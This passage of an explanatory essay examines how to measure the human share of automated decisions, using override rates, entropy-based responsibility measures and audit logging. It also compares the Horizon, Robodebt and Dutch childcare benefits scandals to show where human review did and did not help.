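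Anthropic argues against rules that would require a person to approve every action, because they add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it still advises people to review an agent's actions personally when they involve high-stakes changes to live systems. OpenAI recommends human oversight of large refunds and payments until an organisation has more confidence in the agent. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which actions a person should review.

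*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which drew on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that people cared whether an action matched what they wanted, whether they could undo it and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. By those standards, the council could let its agent refund £40 to a regular supplier and audit a sample later. A change of bank details should wait until an officer has telephoned the supplier, because the council may never recover money sent to a fraudster. An agent that could stop benefit payments would need the same restraint, since a late payment would not undo the harm of a month without money.

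## How can the human share of a decision be measured?

The easiest figure to collect on how much difference a human operator makes is the override rate, the percentage of cases in which the operator departs from the machine's output. A council whose officer checks its software's results, for example, needs only the software's result and the final decision for each claim. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), a paper on how companies can measure their use of AI, describes the override rate and the accuracy of the overrides as core indicators of whether people trust a system to the right degree. The rate is very hard to interpret without knowing how accurate the overrides are.

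### Why the override rate misleads

If operators rarely change the software's output, the software may be nearly always right, or they may have stopped checking it. The Polish counsellors rarely changed a profile, largely because they lacked time.

A high override rate is also hard to interpret. Hospital software often warns doctors about the drugs they are prescribing, and doctors dismiss many of the warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. Reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. In one hospital audit, *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, only 28 of 382 alerts were clinically relevant. The audit covered drugs whose alerts doctors frequently overrode, so alerts in general may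 be relevant more often. But a doctor who dismissed nearly all of the audited alerts would have been exercising good judgement.

The rate also treats every agreement alike. An officer who reads a file, finds a forged payslip and refuses the claim counts as agreeing with the flag, and so does an officer who clicks "refuse" without reading the file. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, make the same point about experiments, where a person's agreement with an AI system does not show how its advice influenced them.

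### Measuring what the machine leaves undecided

Douer and Meyer's Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) model instead measures how hard it still is to predict the officer's decision once the software's output is known. If the flag fully predicts the decision, the officer has contributed nothing of their own, and if it doesn't help predict it at all, the decision is entirely the officer's.

To put a number on this, Douer and Meyer use entropy, a measure of how uncertain a result is before anyone learns it. The unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, a certain result has an entropy of zero, and a lopsided choice falls in between. For a set of possible results with probabilities p, the formula is:

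H = −Σ p log₂ p

Let Y be the machine's classification of a claim and X the officer's decision. H(X) is the uncertainty about the decision, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who knows the classification. The human share is the second divided by the first:

human share = H(X|Y) / H(X), where H(X|Y) = H(X,Y) − H(Y)

H(X,Y) is the joint uncertainty about the classification and the decision. The human share ranges from 0 to 1. Douer and Meyer treat the share as a measure of causal responsibility, so it does not determine who deserves blame.

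Suppose the officer reviews all 1,000 claims, of which the software has flagged 100. One officer clears 5 flagged claims and refuses 9 unflagged ones. The software flags 10% of claims, so:

H(Y) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.469

There are four combinations of flag and decision: 95 claims flagged and refused, 5 flagged and paid, 9 unflagged and refused, and 891 unflagged and paid. Therefore:

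H(X,Y) = −0.095 log₂ 0.095 − 0.005 log₂ 0.005 − 0.009 log₂ 0.009 − 0.891 log₂ 0.891 = 0.570

The remaining uncertainty is 0.570 − 0.469, or 0.101. This officer refuses 104 claims and pays 896, so H(X) is 0.482. The share is 0.101/0.482, or about 0.21. The table compares this officer with one who clears 40 flagged claims and refuses 90 unflagged ones.

| | Officer who changes 14 results | Officer who changes 130 results |
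|---|---|---|
| Flagged: refused / paid | 95 / 5 | 60 / 40 |
| Unflagged: refused / paid | 9 / 891 | 90 / 810 |
| Override rate | 1.4% | 13% |
| H(X,Y) − H(Y) | 0.570 − 0.469 = 0.101 | 0.988 − 0.469 = 0.519 |
| H(X) | 0.482 | 0.610 |
| Human share | 0.21 | 0.85 |

A share of 0.85 means that knowing the flags removes only 15% of the uncertainty about this officer's decisions, not that the officer decided 85% of the claims. The officer refuses 150 claims, 90 of which had no flag, so the flags poorly predict who loses the benefit.

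### When the machine is better than the person

Organisations can also use the model before they install a system to predict what share of the decision a sensible operator would have. For this, Douer and Meyer describe the person and the machine by their sensitivity, which is how well each can tell two kinds of case apart. If fraudulent claims look, on average, two standard deviations more suspicious than honest ones, the sensitivity is 2.

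The model's main prediction is that the human share rises with the person's sensitivity and falls with the machine's. Douer and Meyer calculated the share for an operator who approves or aborts a weapon system's attacks. It drops below 20% once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and is close to zero at more than three times. The operator still makes the final decision in every case, but a rational operator has little reason to depart from advice that is much better than their own judgement.

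When the operator and the software are equally sensitive, the human share is about 60–80% if both are poor, because weak advice adds little to what the operator already sees, and about 40–60% if both are good. The share also rises if the operator and the designers disagree about which errors are worse. An officer who considers wrongful refusals terrible should often depart from the advice of software tuned to catch every fraud, even if the software is better at detecting fraud.

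If time pressure is ignored, the model gives the same human share whether an operator must approve each action or can only step in to stop it. This poses a difficulty for policies that rely on a person's position in the process.

These predictions assume that the operator knows how reliable the machine is, uses all the information perfectly and has evidence independent of the machine's. The council's officer often reads the same records the software has processed, so the officer's real contribution may be smaller than the model predicts.

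### Predicted, measured and felt responsibility

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer tested the model in two laboratory experiments with students in Tel Aviv. The students acted as quality inspectors. On each trial they judged whether a rectangle was an intact item or a defective one, which tended to be longer. A red or green square showed a classification system's output. The researchers set the students' sensitivity by changing how much intact and defective items overlapped in length. Each student completed 100 trials with each of two systems, the first 50 for practice.

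In the first experiment, the 60 students and the systems they worked with had a sensitivity of either 1 (weak) or 2.3 (strong). In the second, 30 weak students worked with two strong systems, one that gave mistakes the same weight as the students' pay scheme did and one so biased towards catching defects that it also marked 65% of intact items as defective. Afterwards, the students answered questions about their own contribution, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 1 to 7.

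| Student and system | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak student, weak system | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak student, strong system | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong student, weak system | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong student, strong system | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Weak student, strong system (second experiment) | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Weak student, strong system with different priorities | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

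The predictions ranked the six conditions in nearly the right order, and the correlation between predicted and measured shares was 0.98. But predictions can correlate highly with measurements and still be far off. For weak students with a strong system, the predicted share was 12% and the measured share was 46%, a gap that the second experiment reproduced. Douer and Meyer attribute this to students overestimating their own ability compared with the system's.

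In the first experiment, these students reached a combined sensitivity of 2.0 with the system's help, while the system alone had 2.3. They would have made better decisions by ignoring the rectangles and copying the coloured square. A manager who looked only at their share of 46% might have missed this and approved of their independence.

How much the students felt they had contributed closely matched their measured share, with a correlation of 0.94. However, this feeling depended more on how good they thought the system was than on their actual contribution. The students also received feedback after every trial, unlike the council's officer. How responsible participants felt was a poorer guide in the drone experiment, where none of them could have prevented the final crash.

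The expanded formula in the paper on these experiments has a misprint. It subtracts H(X) instead of H(Y), which with the council's figures would give shares of 0.18 and 0.62 rather than the correct 0.21 and 0.85.

### Independence is not quality

An officer who tosses a coin for every claim has a human share of 1, because the flags do not help predict the toss. An officer who does the opposite of whatever the software recommends has a share of 0, despite an override rate of 100%, because the flag predicts every decision. A conscientious officer who reads every file and happens to agree with the software each time also scores 0. The share therefore measures how independent the decisions are of the output, but it does not distinguish careful agreement from careless agreement.

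To measure quality, an organisation needs to know which decisions were right. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proposes comparing how well an ideal decision-maker could do using only the AI's predictions with how well it could do using the human decisions too. The coin-tosser would add nothing on this measure, because a coin carries no information about fraud. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) applies a similar approach to an experiment. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the information value available for the task, and unaided people's decisions contained about 15%. The decisions of people who had seen the predictions contained only about 30%, so those people had improved but had left much of the AI's information unused.

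### What an average hides

Suppose the officer follows the software on 999 claims and overrides it on one, clearing a flagged claim and saving a family from eviction. The officer's share is below 0.02, because the formula measures how often the officer departs from the output, not how much is at stake when they do.

An average can also hide the fact that some people received real consideration and others received none. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a recruiting manager who studies candidates with a "green" score but only glances at "red" ones before rejecting them. If there are 100 of each, and the manager invites half of the green candidates and no red ones, the manager's overall share is about 0.62, even though the outcome for red candidates depended only on the score. An employer would notice this only by looking at each colour separately.

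The measured share also depends on which cases are included. The council's officer normally receives only the 100 flagged claims. If the council applied the formula to those alone, any officer who paid some and refused others would score 1, because every claim would have the same classification. Including the 900 claims that the software pays automatically gives a more sensible answer. An officer who clears 40 of the 100 flagged claims then has a share of about 0.30, and one who clears five has about 0.06.

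Another assumption of the model is that the probabilities stay the same over time. If an officer reads carefully in the morning and approves everything after lunch, the human share differs between the two periods, and a single figure for the day is wrong for both. Douer and Meyer suggest repeating the calculation at different times to see whether the result stabilises.

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, show that the measured human share can depend greatly on which probabilities one uses. At an Israeli dairy, an alarm signals that a milk container is empty, and the control-room operator flushes it with detergent. The alarm is right 99.975% of the time. Flushing a container that still holds milk costs 5,040 shekels on average, and checking an empty one costs 750 shekels in lost production. Even an operator who suspects a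 false alarm should still flush the container, because it will be empty in 99.775% of such cases, so a rational operator's share of the decision is zero.

The researchers then described to five people at the dairy an accident in which a worker obeyed a false alarm and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator thought the worker bore little responsibility, while the shift supervisor and the managers assigned a great deal. Douer and colleagues consider the managers' view unfair to someone who rightly trusted the alarm. But in the scenario the shift supervisor had filled the container only half an hour earlier, and a full one normally lasts about four hours, so this alarm was much more likely to be false than the average alarm. The worker may not have known this, but the supervisor complained that the worker could have asked.

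### Measuring a single decision

A claimant who has lost a benefit wants to know about one decision, and entropy cannot be calculated from a single event. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a measure that can deal with one case, based on how close a person came to being decisive:

degree of responsibility = 1/(N + 1)

N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the person's own action made the difference. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, any one of the six supporters could have changed the result, so N is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one supporter's vote became decisive, so each has a degree of 1/6. Someone whose action was not a cause has a degree of 0.

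Suppose the council's officer refuses a flagged claim without reading it. The claimant would have received the money if the officer had paid, so the officer's degree is 1. In the ResQu model, an officer who refuses every flagged claim and pays all the others has a human share of 0. Both results are correct, because the degree measures the officer's power to change this outcome and the human share measures how much the officer's decisions vary independently of the flags. If paying a flagged claim also needs the signature of a manager who would have withheld it, the officer's degree falls to 1/2.

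These degrees need not add up to 1. All six majority voters in the 6–5 election have a degree of 1, and the fraud manager could have the same degree of 1 as the officer if a slightly higher threshold would have spared the claimant. Douer and Meyer object that the measure applies to known past actions, whereas a system designer needs to predict an average over uncertain future cases. They also argue that people and machines usually do interdependent work, unlike voters, who are interchangeable.

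A person can be decisive without knowing what would happen, so Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which averages the degree of responsibility over the situations the person considered possible. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which, that marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. Each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern add that what a person should have known may matter more than what they did know. An officer who thought a flagged claim had a 10% chance of being honest would have a degree of blame of 0.1 for wrongly refusing it. If the officer should have read the file, and it would have raised that chance to 90%, the degree of blame would be 0.9.

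In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) later developed two measures for single events. One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the person. In their example, a warning system's alert indicates a 72% probability of a problem, while the operator's own observation indicates 1%. Combining the two correctly gives 8%, which is much closer to the operator's figure, and by their formula the operator supplied 79% of the information.

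The other measure rates how reasonable the action was by comparing its expected benefit with that of the best available action. The operator in the example ignored the alert, and although the problem turned out to be real, the decision still scores 1, the maximum, because ignoring the alert was the better choice given an 8% risk. This protects operators from being judged only by the outcome. But an investigator would have to reconstruct what the operator saw and put a value on each outcome. The score for a less-than-best action also depends on the units used for those values. An action that scores 0.78 would score about 0.08 if all the values were ten times larger.

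### What an organisation could log

Each of these measures needs different records.

| Measure | What the council would have to record |
|---|---|
| Override rate | The software's output and the final decision on each claim |
| Human share | The same for all 1,000 claims, with dates and types of claim so that it can calculate separate shares |
| Influence of the output | The officer's provisional decision before seeing the output, and the final decision |
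| Quality of overrides | The right answer for a random sample of claims, including those where the officer agreed with the software |
| 1/(N + 1) | Who could have changed the result, whose approval it needed and what would have happened by default |
| Information and reasonableness in one case | What the officer saw, how reliable the software was on such claims, and the costs of each mistake |

The provisional decision is the most useful addition, because it helps separate independent agreement from deference. Suppose the officer decides 100 claims with the flags hidden, then sees the software's recommendations, ten of which differ from those decisions. The officer switches to the software's recommendation on six claims, four of them correctly, and keeps the original decision on the other four, three of them correctly. The record then shows four errors corrected, two introduced, three avoided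 and one left in place. The final override rate of 4% shows none of these results. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses these four categories, and warns that nobody can infer reliance from cases like the other 90, where the officer and the software agreed from the start.

Collecting provisional decisions on every claim would take a lot of time, so the council might do it for a monthly sample and rely on written records for the rest. In *Human review*, the ICO expects organisations to log overrides with reasons and to record what reviewers considered when making their final decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends also requiring reasons for agreement and auditing a sample of agreements. Written reasons can become a formality, particularly if the officer can paste the same sentence into every case. A record of which documents the officer opened, and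 for how long, is less likely to be misleading by accident, though the officer may have opened a document without reading it.

The ICO also suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives reviewers misleading information to test whether their input is meaningful. The council could add 20 invented, wrongly flagged claims to the officer's work and count how many the officer clears. Unlike with the override rate, the council would know the right result, which is 20. The invented errors would need to be about as hard to spot as real ones, because an officer who notices that a claimant's age is listed as 190 may still miss a decimal point misplaced by an employer.

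## How were the roles divided in decisions that went badly wrong?

Public bodies in Britain, Australia and the Netherlands have each used software to demand money from thousands of people who did not owe it. The British case concerned post office accounts, the Australian one welfare payments and the Dutch one childcare benefits. Courts and official inquiries have examined all three, so there is unusually good evidence about who designed what, what the people handling the cases could see, and who knew that something was wrong. Lawyers gave several of the warnings in writing, though hindsight can make a warning look clearer than it was at the time.

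### Horizon and the missing money

Sub-postmasters run most British post offices as contractors of the Post Office, a state-owned company. From about September 1999 they had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu. Staff entered each transaction, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. If the sub-postmaster then counted less than that, the system showed a shortfall, and the Post Office treated it as the sub-postmaster's debt.

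A shortfall could appear when no money had gone missing. In October 2015 someone at the branch in Dalmellington, in Scotland, was recording the arrival of £8,000 in cash when the screen seemed to freeze. They kept pressing the key, and Horizon recorded four deliveries of £8,000 instead of one, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu later found more than 100 occurrences of the same fault, going back to 2010.

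The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), chaired by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could show false gains and losses. Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known this too. Yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" for as long as the first version was in use. The version that replaced it in 2010 had faults with the same effect, and employees of both companies knew about them. Williams is no longer sure that the version now in use is as robust as he had assumed.

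Sub-postmasters used the software every day, but they were mainly the people affected. The operators were the Post Office's investigators, contract managers and lawyers, who decided whether to demand the money, end a contract or prosecute.

### What each side could see

A sub-postmaster could print reports of the branch's transactions but could not search Fujitsu's records for a fault that might explain a shortfall. The High Court found in 2019 that Fujitsu staff could insert or change data in a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster knowing. The Post Office had denied this for years.

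Horizon's screen also made it difficult to dispute a shortfall. At the end of each trading period, the sub-postmaster had to make good the shortfall or accept it as a debt before starting the next period. Horizon had no button for disputing the figure, so anyone who disagreed had to telephone a helpline. Some people who could neither explain a shortfall nor pay it declared cash that they did not have, and the Post Office could then prosecute them for false accounting. The Post Office had given them something close to the pseudo-choice that the drone researchers warned about, with the added danger that one of the options was a crime.

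Lee Castleton, who ran a Post Office branch in Bridlington, called the helpline 91 times about unexplained shortfalls. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000. He could not afford a lawyer, lost the case in 2007 and went bankrupt after the court ordered him to pay costs of about £321,000.

Castleton could see only his own branch, while the Post Office and Fujitsu could see many. The inquiry found that sub-postmasters had begun to complain about false data almost as soon as Horizon arrived. A single complaint might reasonably have suggested carelessness or theft, but similar complaints from unconnected branches were a reason to examine the software. The Post Office continued to insist that Horizon was reliable even after members of Parliament took up the complaints.

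Between 2000 and the autumn of 2013, the Post Office used Horizon's figures to prosecute sub-postmasters and branch staff in England and Wales. It was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. Independent prosecutors did not solve the problem, because the public authorities that brought the cases in Scotland and Northern Ireland mostly relied on the same kind of data. The inquiry found that the prosecution in each case had stated or implied that the data was wholly reliable. About 7.5% of defendants are thought to have been acquitted. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. It concluded that the Post Office had failed to investigate the supposed losses properly and to disclose what it knew about Horizon's faults.

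In July 2013 a barrister also warned the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence in its prosecutions had not disclosed faults he knew about. The prosecutions stopped that autumn, but the Post Office did not disclose the advice to the people already convicted. It then fought a group claim by about 555 people, and the High Court accepted their main arguments in two judgments in 2019. Lord Beamish, a long-standing campaigner on the affair, said the Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money on its defence.

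### The presumption that computers work

In English law, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 once made computer evidence inadmissible unless someone could show that the computer had been operating properly at the relevant time. In *The Law Commission and section 69*, Christie (2023) examines how this requirement ended. In 1995 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, provisionally proposed repealing section 69 without replacing it. Parliament repealed it in 1999, the year Horizon was launched.

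This left the courts with a common-law presumption that a computer was operating correctly "unless there is evidence to ...", as the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) puts it. A defendant needs evidence to challenge this presumption, and in the Horizon cases most of that evidence belonged to the Post Office and Fujitsu.

It is less clear how much the presumption contributed to the convictions. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* notes that, to its author's knowledge, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a case against a sub-postmaster. It may still have influenced what lawyers on both sides thought they needed to prove. Section 69, which required proof of a computer's reliability, might not have saved many defendants. In 1993 the House of Lords accepted that a witness who was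 familiar with a system, but not a computer expert, could vouch for it. A Fujitsu employee could presumably have done so for Horizon, and the requirement would then have helped defendants only if that employee disclosed the known faults.

Parliament returned to the question in February 2026, when Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69, according to Parallel Parliament's record, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Her narrower version in March would have abolished the presumption but let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Supporters pointed to stricter rules abroad. In the same record, Lord Arbuthnot quotes a letter in which the minister said that digital evidence in France must be shown to be reliable and unaltered, and that German courts rely on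 a system's output only if the system has met formal test protocols.

Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after the minister indicated that she would act through the rules of criminal procedure instead. Baroness Kidron asked how anyone accused because of a computer error could defend themselves without proper access to the system. Castleton had faced this difficulty two decades earlier.

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) show that it approved draft changes on computer evidence for ministers to discuss with the peers. It was also worried about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof, in every case, that a computer had worked correctly. The concern is fair, because many trials involve phone records, bank statements or CCTV, and few defendants dispute that the equipment worked. But Chakrabarti's second version would have required proof only when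 someone had reasonable grounds for a challenge. The committee's next set of changes, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly took effect on 5 October and did not amend the part of the rules on hearsay, where one would expect the draft changes to appear. None of these steps removed the presumption.

### Who has answered for Horizon

The inquiry reported many hundreds of wrongful convictions and many thousands of people whom the Post Office wrongly held liable for losses. About 10,000 people were eligible claimants in the compensation schemes by mid-2025. Some had lost a few hundred pounds, while others had gone to prison, become seriously ill or lost their homes and businesses. The BBC reported the inquiry's finding that at least 59 people had contemplated suicide, ten of whom had attempted it. According to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused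 at least 13 suicides*, Williams found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them.

Parliament passed a law in 2024 that quashed most of the remaining convictions. The state has also paid most of the compensation. BTW Media's *Fujitsu Horizon and the supplier record behind a public accounting scandal* cites government data that put compensation at about £1.628 billion by June 2026. Many people took a fixed offer of £75,000 rather than wait for an individual assessment. Williams was concerned that some had settled for too little, and recommended that the government consider letting them appeal. Parallel Parliament's *Written Statements* (2026) shows that the government was setting up an appeals process in May 2026, although permission to appeal would not guarantee a larger award.

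Fujitsu (2025) apologised for its part in the sub-postmasters' suffering and said it was talking to the government about contributing to the compensation. About a year later, a committee of MPs was still urging it to make an interim payment "immediately", according to the Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*. Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026* reports that Castleton is suing Fujitsu and the Post Office, and that the police are investigating. In June 2026 the Post Office's former general counsel, who had led its defence against the group claim, was facing a disciplinary council.

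The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry cannot decide whether anyone is liable in civil or criminal law. Its remaining five volumes will set out the evidence on what individuals knew, and the people Sir Wyn Williams intends to criticise have a right to respond before he publishes the volumes. In July, Williams wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026) that he was still "some months away" from finishing. In mid-November, the inquiry's website still listed only the first volume.

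The Post Office has also returned to court over Capture, an earlier accounting program that ran on individual computers. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Beamish complained in March 2026 that the Post Office was opposing the first Capture appeal, even though the government had agreed to compensate the people affected. The convicted woman had died, and her elderly husband was waiting for the result.

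### Robodebt and the averaged year

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was based on a much simpler mistake. Unemployment and student benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave their total income from an employer for a year or period of employment. The Department of Human Services compared those records with the income people had reported to its welfare agency, Centrelink. If the two differed and the person gave no explanation that the department accepted, the software spread the income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt.

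Suppose a woman receives a benefit of $560 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100. (The real rules were more complicated.) She has no work for the first 13 fortnights of the year and receives the full benefit. She then finds a job, stops claiming and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13, or $26,000 in total.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
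| What she earned each fortnight | $0 | $2,000 |
| What averaging assumes she earned | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $560 | None |
| Benefit due on her real earnings | $560 | None claimed |
| Benefit due on the averaged earnings | $110 | None claimed |

The figure of $110 comes from 560 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100). The software would conclude that Centrelink had overpaid her by $450 in each of the first 13 fortnights:

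false debt = 13 × (560 − 110) = $5,850

She owes nothing. The department could also add a 10% recovery fee, which would bring the demand to $6,435.

Averaging could also create a debt for someone who claimed all year. Suppose a casual worker alternates between earning nothing one fortnight and $2,000 the next. He is entitled to $560 in each of the 13 fortnights without work and to nothing in the others, a total of $7,280. Averaging treats his income as $1,000 every fortnight, which would entitle him to only $110 each time, or $2,860 over the year. He would receive a demand for the $4,420 difference even if he had reported everything correctly. People with irregular work, many of them on low incomes, were therefore especially at risk of false debts.

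Before Robodebt, the department treated a mismatch between the two sets of records as a reason to investigate. An officer looked at the case, could ask the employer for payslips, and would probably have noticed that the woman in the first example had stopped claiming when she found a job. Under the new scheme, the department wrote to people and asked them to explain the difference themselves, sometimes for work done years earlier. The number of people it could pursue rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. In effect, the department moved the checking from the operator to the affected person, who could not see the department's records and sometimes no longer had payslips.

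Officers sometimes used averaging before 2015, so having a person in the process did not guarantee a lawful result. But they used it on a much smaller scale, and usually after trying to find better evidence.

### The legal advice on Robodebt

The law required the department to establish what a person had earned in each fortnight, and an average alone could not do that. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, said so in late 2014, before the scheme began. An early briefing to the minister acknowledged that the plan might need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 said no new legislation was needed and did not mention that the scheme would rely on averaging.

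The department received further warnings. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, which would have taken the case to a level of the tribunal that publishes its decisions. The ruling therefore stayed out of public view, and the department kept issuing debts on the same basis. In 2018 a law firm gave the department draft advice that the practice was unlawful, but officials never asked the firm to finalise it.

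The scheme stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019. Shortly afterwards, the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no valid basis for a debt it had demanded from Deanna Amato, a former student. Nouws notes that the ruling followed years of criticism from people who had received debts and from national inquiries.

A Royal Commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that officials had misled both Cabinet and the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government. It also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debts. The Commission criticised both the officials who ran the scheme and the ministers who had promoted or defended it. Scott Morrison, who was the minister when the scheme was proposed and later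 became prime minister, rejected the Commission's finding that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled.

The government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the judge who approved the first class action settlement in 2021. It repaid what it had collected, cancelled the other debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million, after the Royal Commission revealed how much officials had known. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had between them broken the service's code of conduct 97 times. Most of them had left by then, so it could not demote or dismiss them. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the six people whom the Royal Commission referred to it, but reversed that decision in February 2025.

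### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority paid parents a monthly advance towards childcare costs and later checked whether they had been entitled to it. From 2013 it used a risk model to help choose which applications to check. Unlike Horizon and Robodebt, this model used machine learning. It derived its scores from past applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect. Its inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

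Caseworkers had to check the highest-scoring applications by hand. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that they were not given the reasons for a score. A caseworker who knew that low income or nationality had raised the score might have given it little weight. Without that information, caseworkers could only take a high score as a sign that something was wrong somewhere in the file, which gave them a reason to keep asking for documents.

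A rule separate from the model determined what happened next. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves, and if they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the tax authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit. Suppose a family's childcare cost €12,000, the state paid €10,000 of it, and the parents could prove that they had paid €1,800 of their €2,000 share. A proportionate rule would recognise costs of €11,800 and pay five-sixths of them, or about €9,833. The parents would then have to return about €167, whereas the all-or-nothing rule required them to return the full €10,000.

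Together, the model and the rule could discriminate between parents who kept equally good records. Suppose one in ten parents in every group has a small gap in their paperwork. If officials check 300 out of 1,000 foreign parents and 50 out of 1,000 Dutch parents, about 30 foreign parents and about five Dutch parents will lose a year's benefit. Those results could then become training data that appeared to confirm that foreign parents were riskier.

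Apart from the model, a special anti-fraud team investigated childcare agencies and stopped payments to whole groups of their customers, often without evidence against the individual parents. If the authority decided that a parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, it refused to let them repay in instalments. Nouws describes how false accusations pushed a large group of people into debt and left them with very few ways to challenge the decisions. He calls such situations "algorithmic Kafka", in which people are trapped in a digital bureaucracy and do not know how to solve the problems it has caused them.

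Appeals did little to help because the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years, until it changed its interpretation in October 2019. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of one group of parents, and an internal legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, wrote that the tax authority had acted wrongly towards them and should compensate them. Managers did not follow her advice.

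A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the affair had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers, Parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The following month, prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority, and the government resigned a week later. In 2021 the Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data. The state offered each recognised victim at least €30,000. As in Britain and Australia, taxpayers have paid most of the cost.

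### What better human review could have caught

| | Horizon | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What designers fixed | How to calculate a branch's balance, with no button for disputing it | Averaging as a substitute for missing fortnightly records | A risk model with nationality among its inputs |
| What the output said | This branch is short by a stated sum | This person owes a stated sum | This application is high-risk |
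| What operators could see and change | Post Office staff could drop a case or ask Fujitsu for more data | Few officers saw a case before the debt went out | Caseworkers saw a score without reasons and applied a harsh recovery rule |
| What managers did with warnings | Denied the faults and fought the claims | Left legal advice unfinished and did not appeal adverse rulings | Did not follow an internal lawyer's advice |
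| Who bore the harm | Sub-postmasters, branch staff and their families | Current and former welfare recipients | Parents and children, with foreign parents at greater risk |
| Who has answered | The state has paid compensation; police and disciplinary cases continue | The state has settled; officials broke the code of conduct | The government resigned; the state has paid fines and compensation |
| Machine learning | No | No | Yes, in the risk model |

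Two of the three systems, Robodebt and Horizon, involved no machine learning. Robodebt calculated debts with arithmetic that anyone could do on a calculator, and Horizon was accounting software. Rules that apply only to systems that learn from data would therefore not have covered either system, or most of the damage from the Dutch recovery rule.

Individual review would have helped most in Robodebt. An officer with the payslips could have found in minutes that the woman in the example owed nothing. But the department wanted to pursue far more people than its officers could check, so proper review would have removed much of the saving it had introduced the scheme to make. Officers also could not have fixed the scheme's legal basis. If the department had told them to accept an average whenever payslips were missing, they would have approved the same unlawful debts individually.

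More careful investigators at the Post Office might have prevented many prosecutions by looking for signs of stolen money, such as unexplained spending or deposits, and by taking sub-postmasters' complaints about the computer seriously. These steps would often not have explained the shortfall, because a false loss and a real one could look identical in a branch's accounts. Telling them apart required comparing branches and searching Fujitsu's records of known faults, which no sub-postmaster could do and few investigators attempted.

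Showing the Dutch caseworkers the reasons for each score could have exposed the use of nationality and saved some parents from repeated checks. But a caseworker who correctly found €200 missing from a parent's contribution would still have had to reclaim €10,000. Under that rule, more careful checking could even have ruined more families, because it would have found more of these small shortfalls.

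## Who is morally responsible when the outcome is harmful?

Public inquiries can establish who wrote a faulty rule, who ignored a warning and who demanded the money. Whether any of them deserves blame also depends on what they knew and what they could have done.

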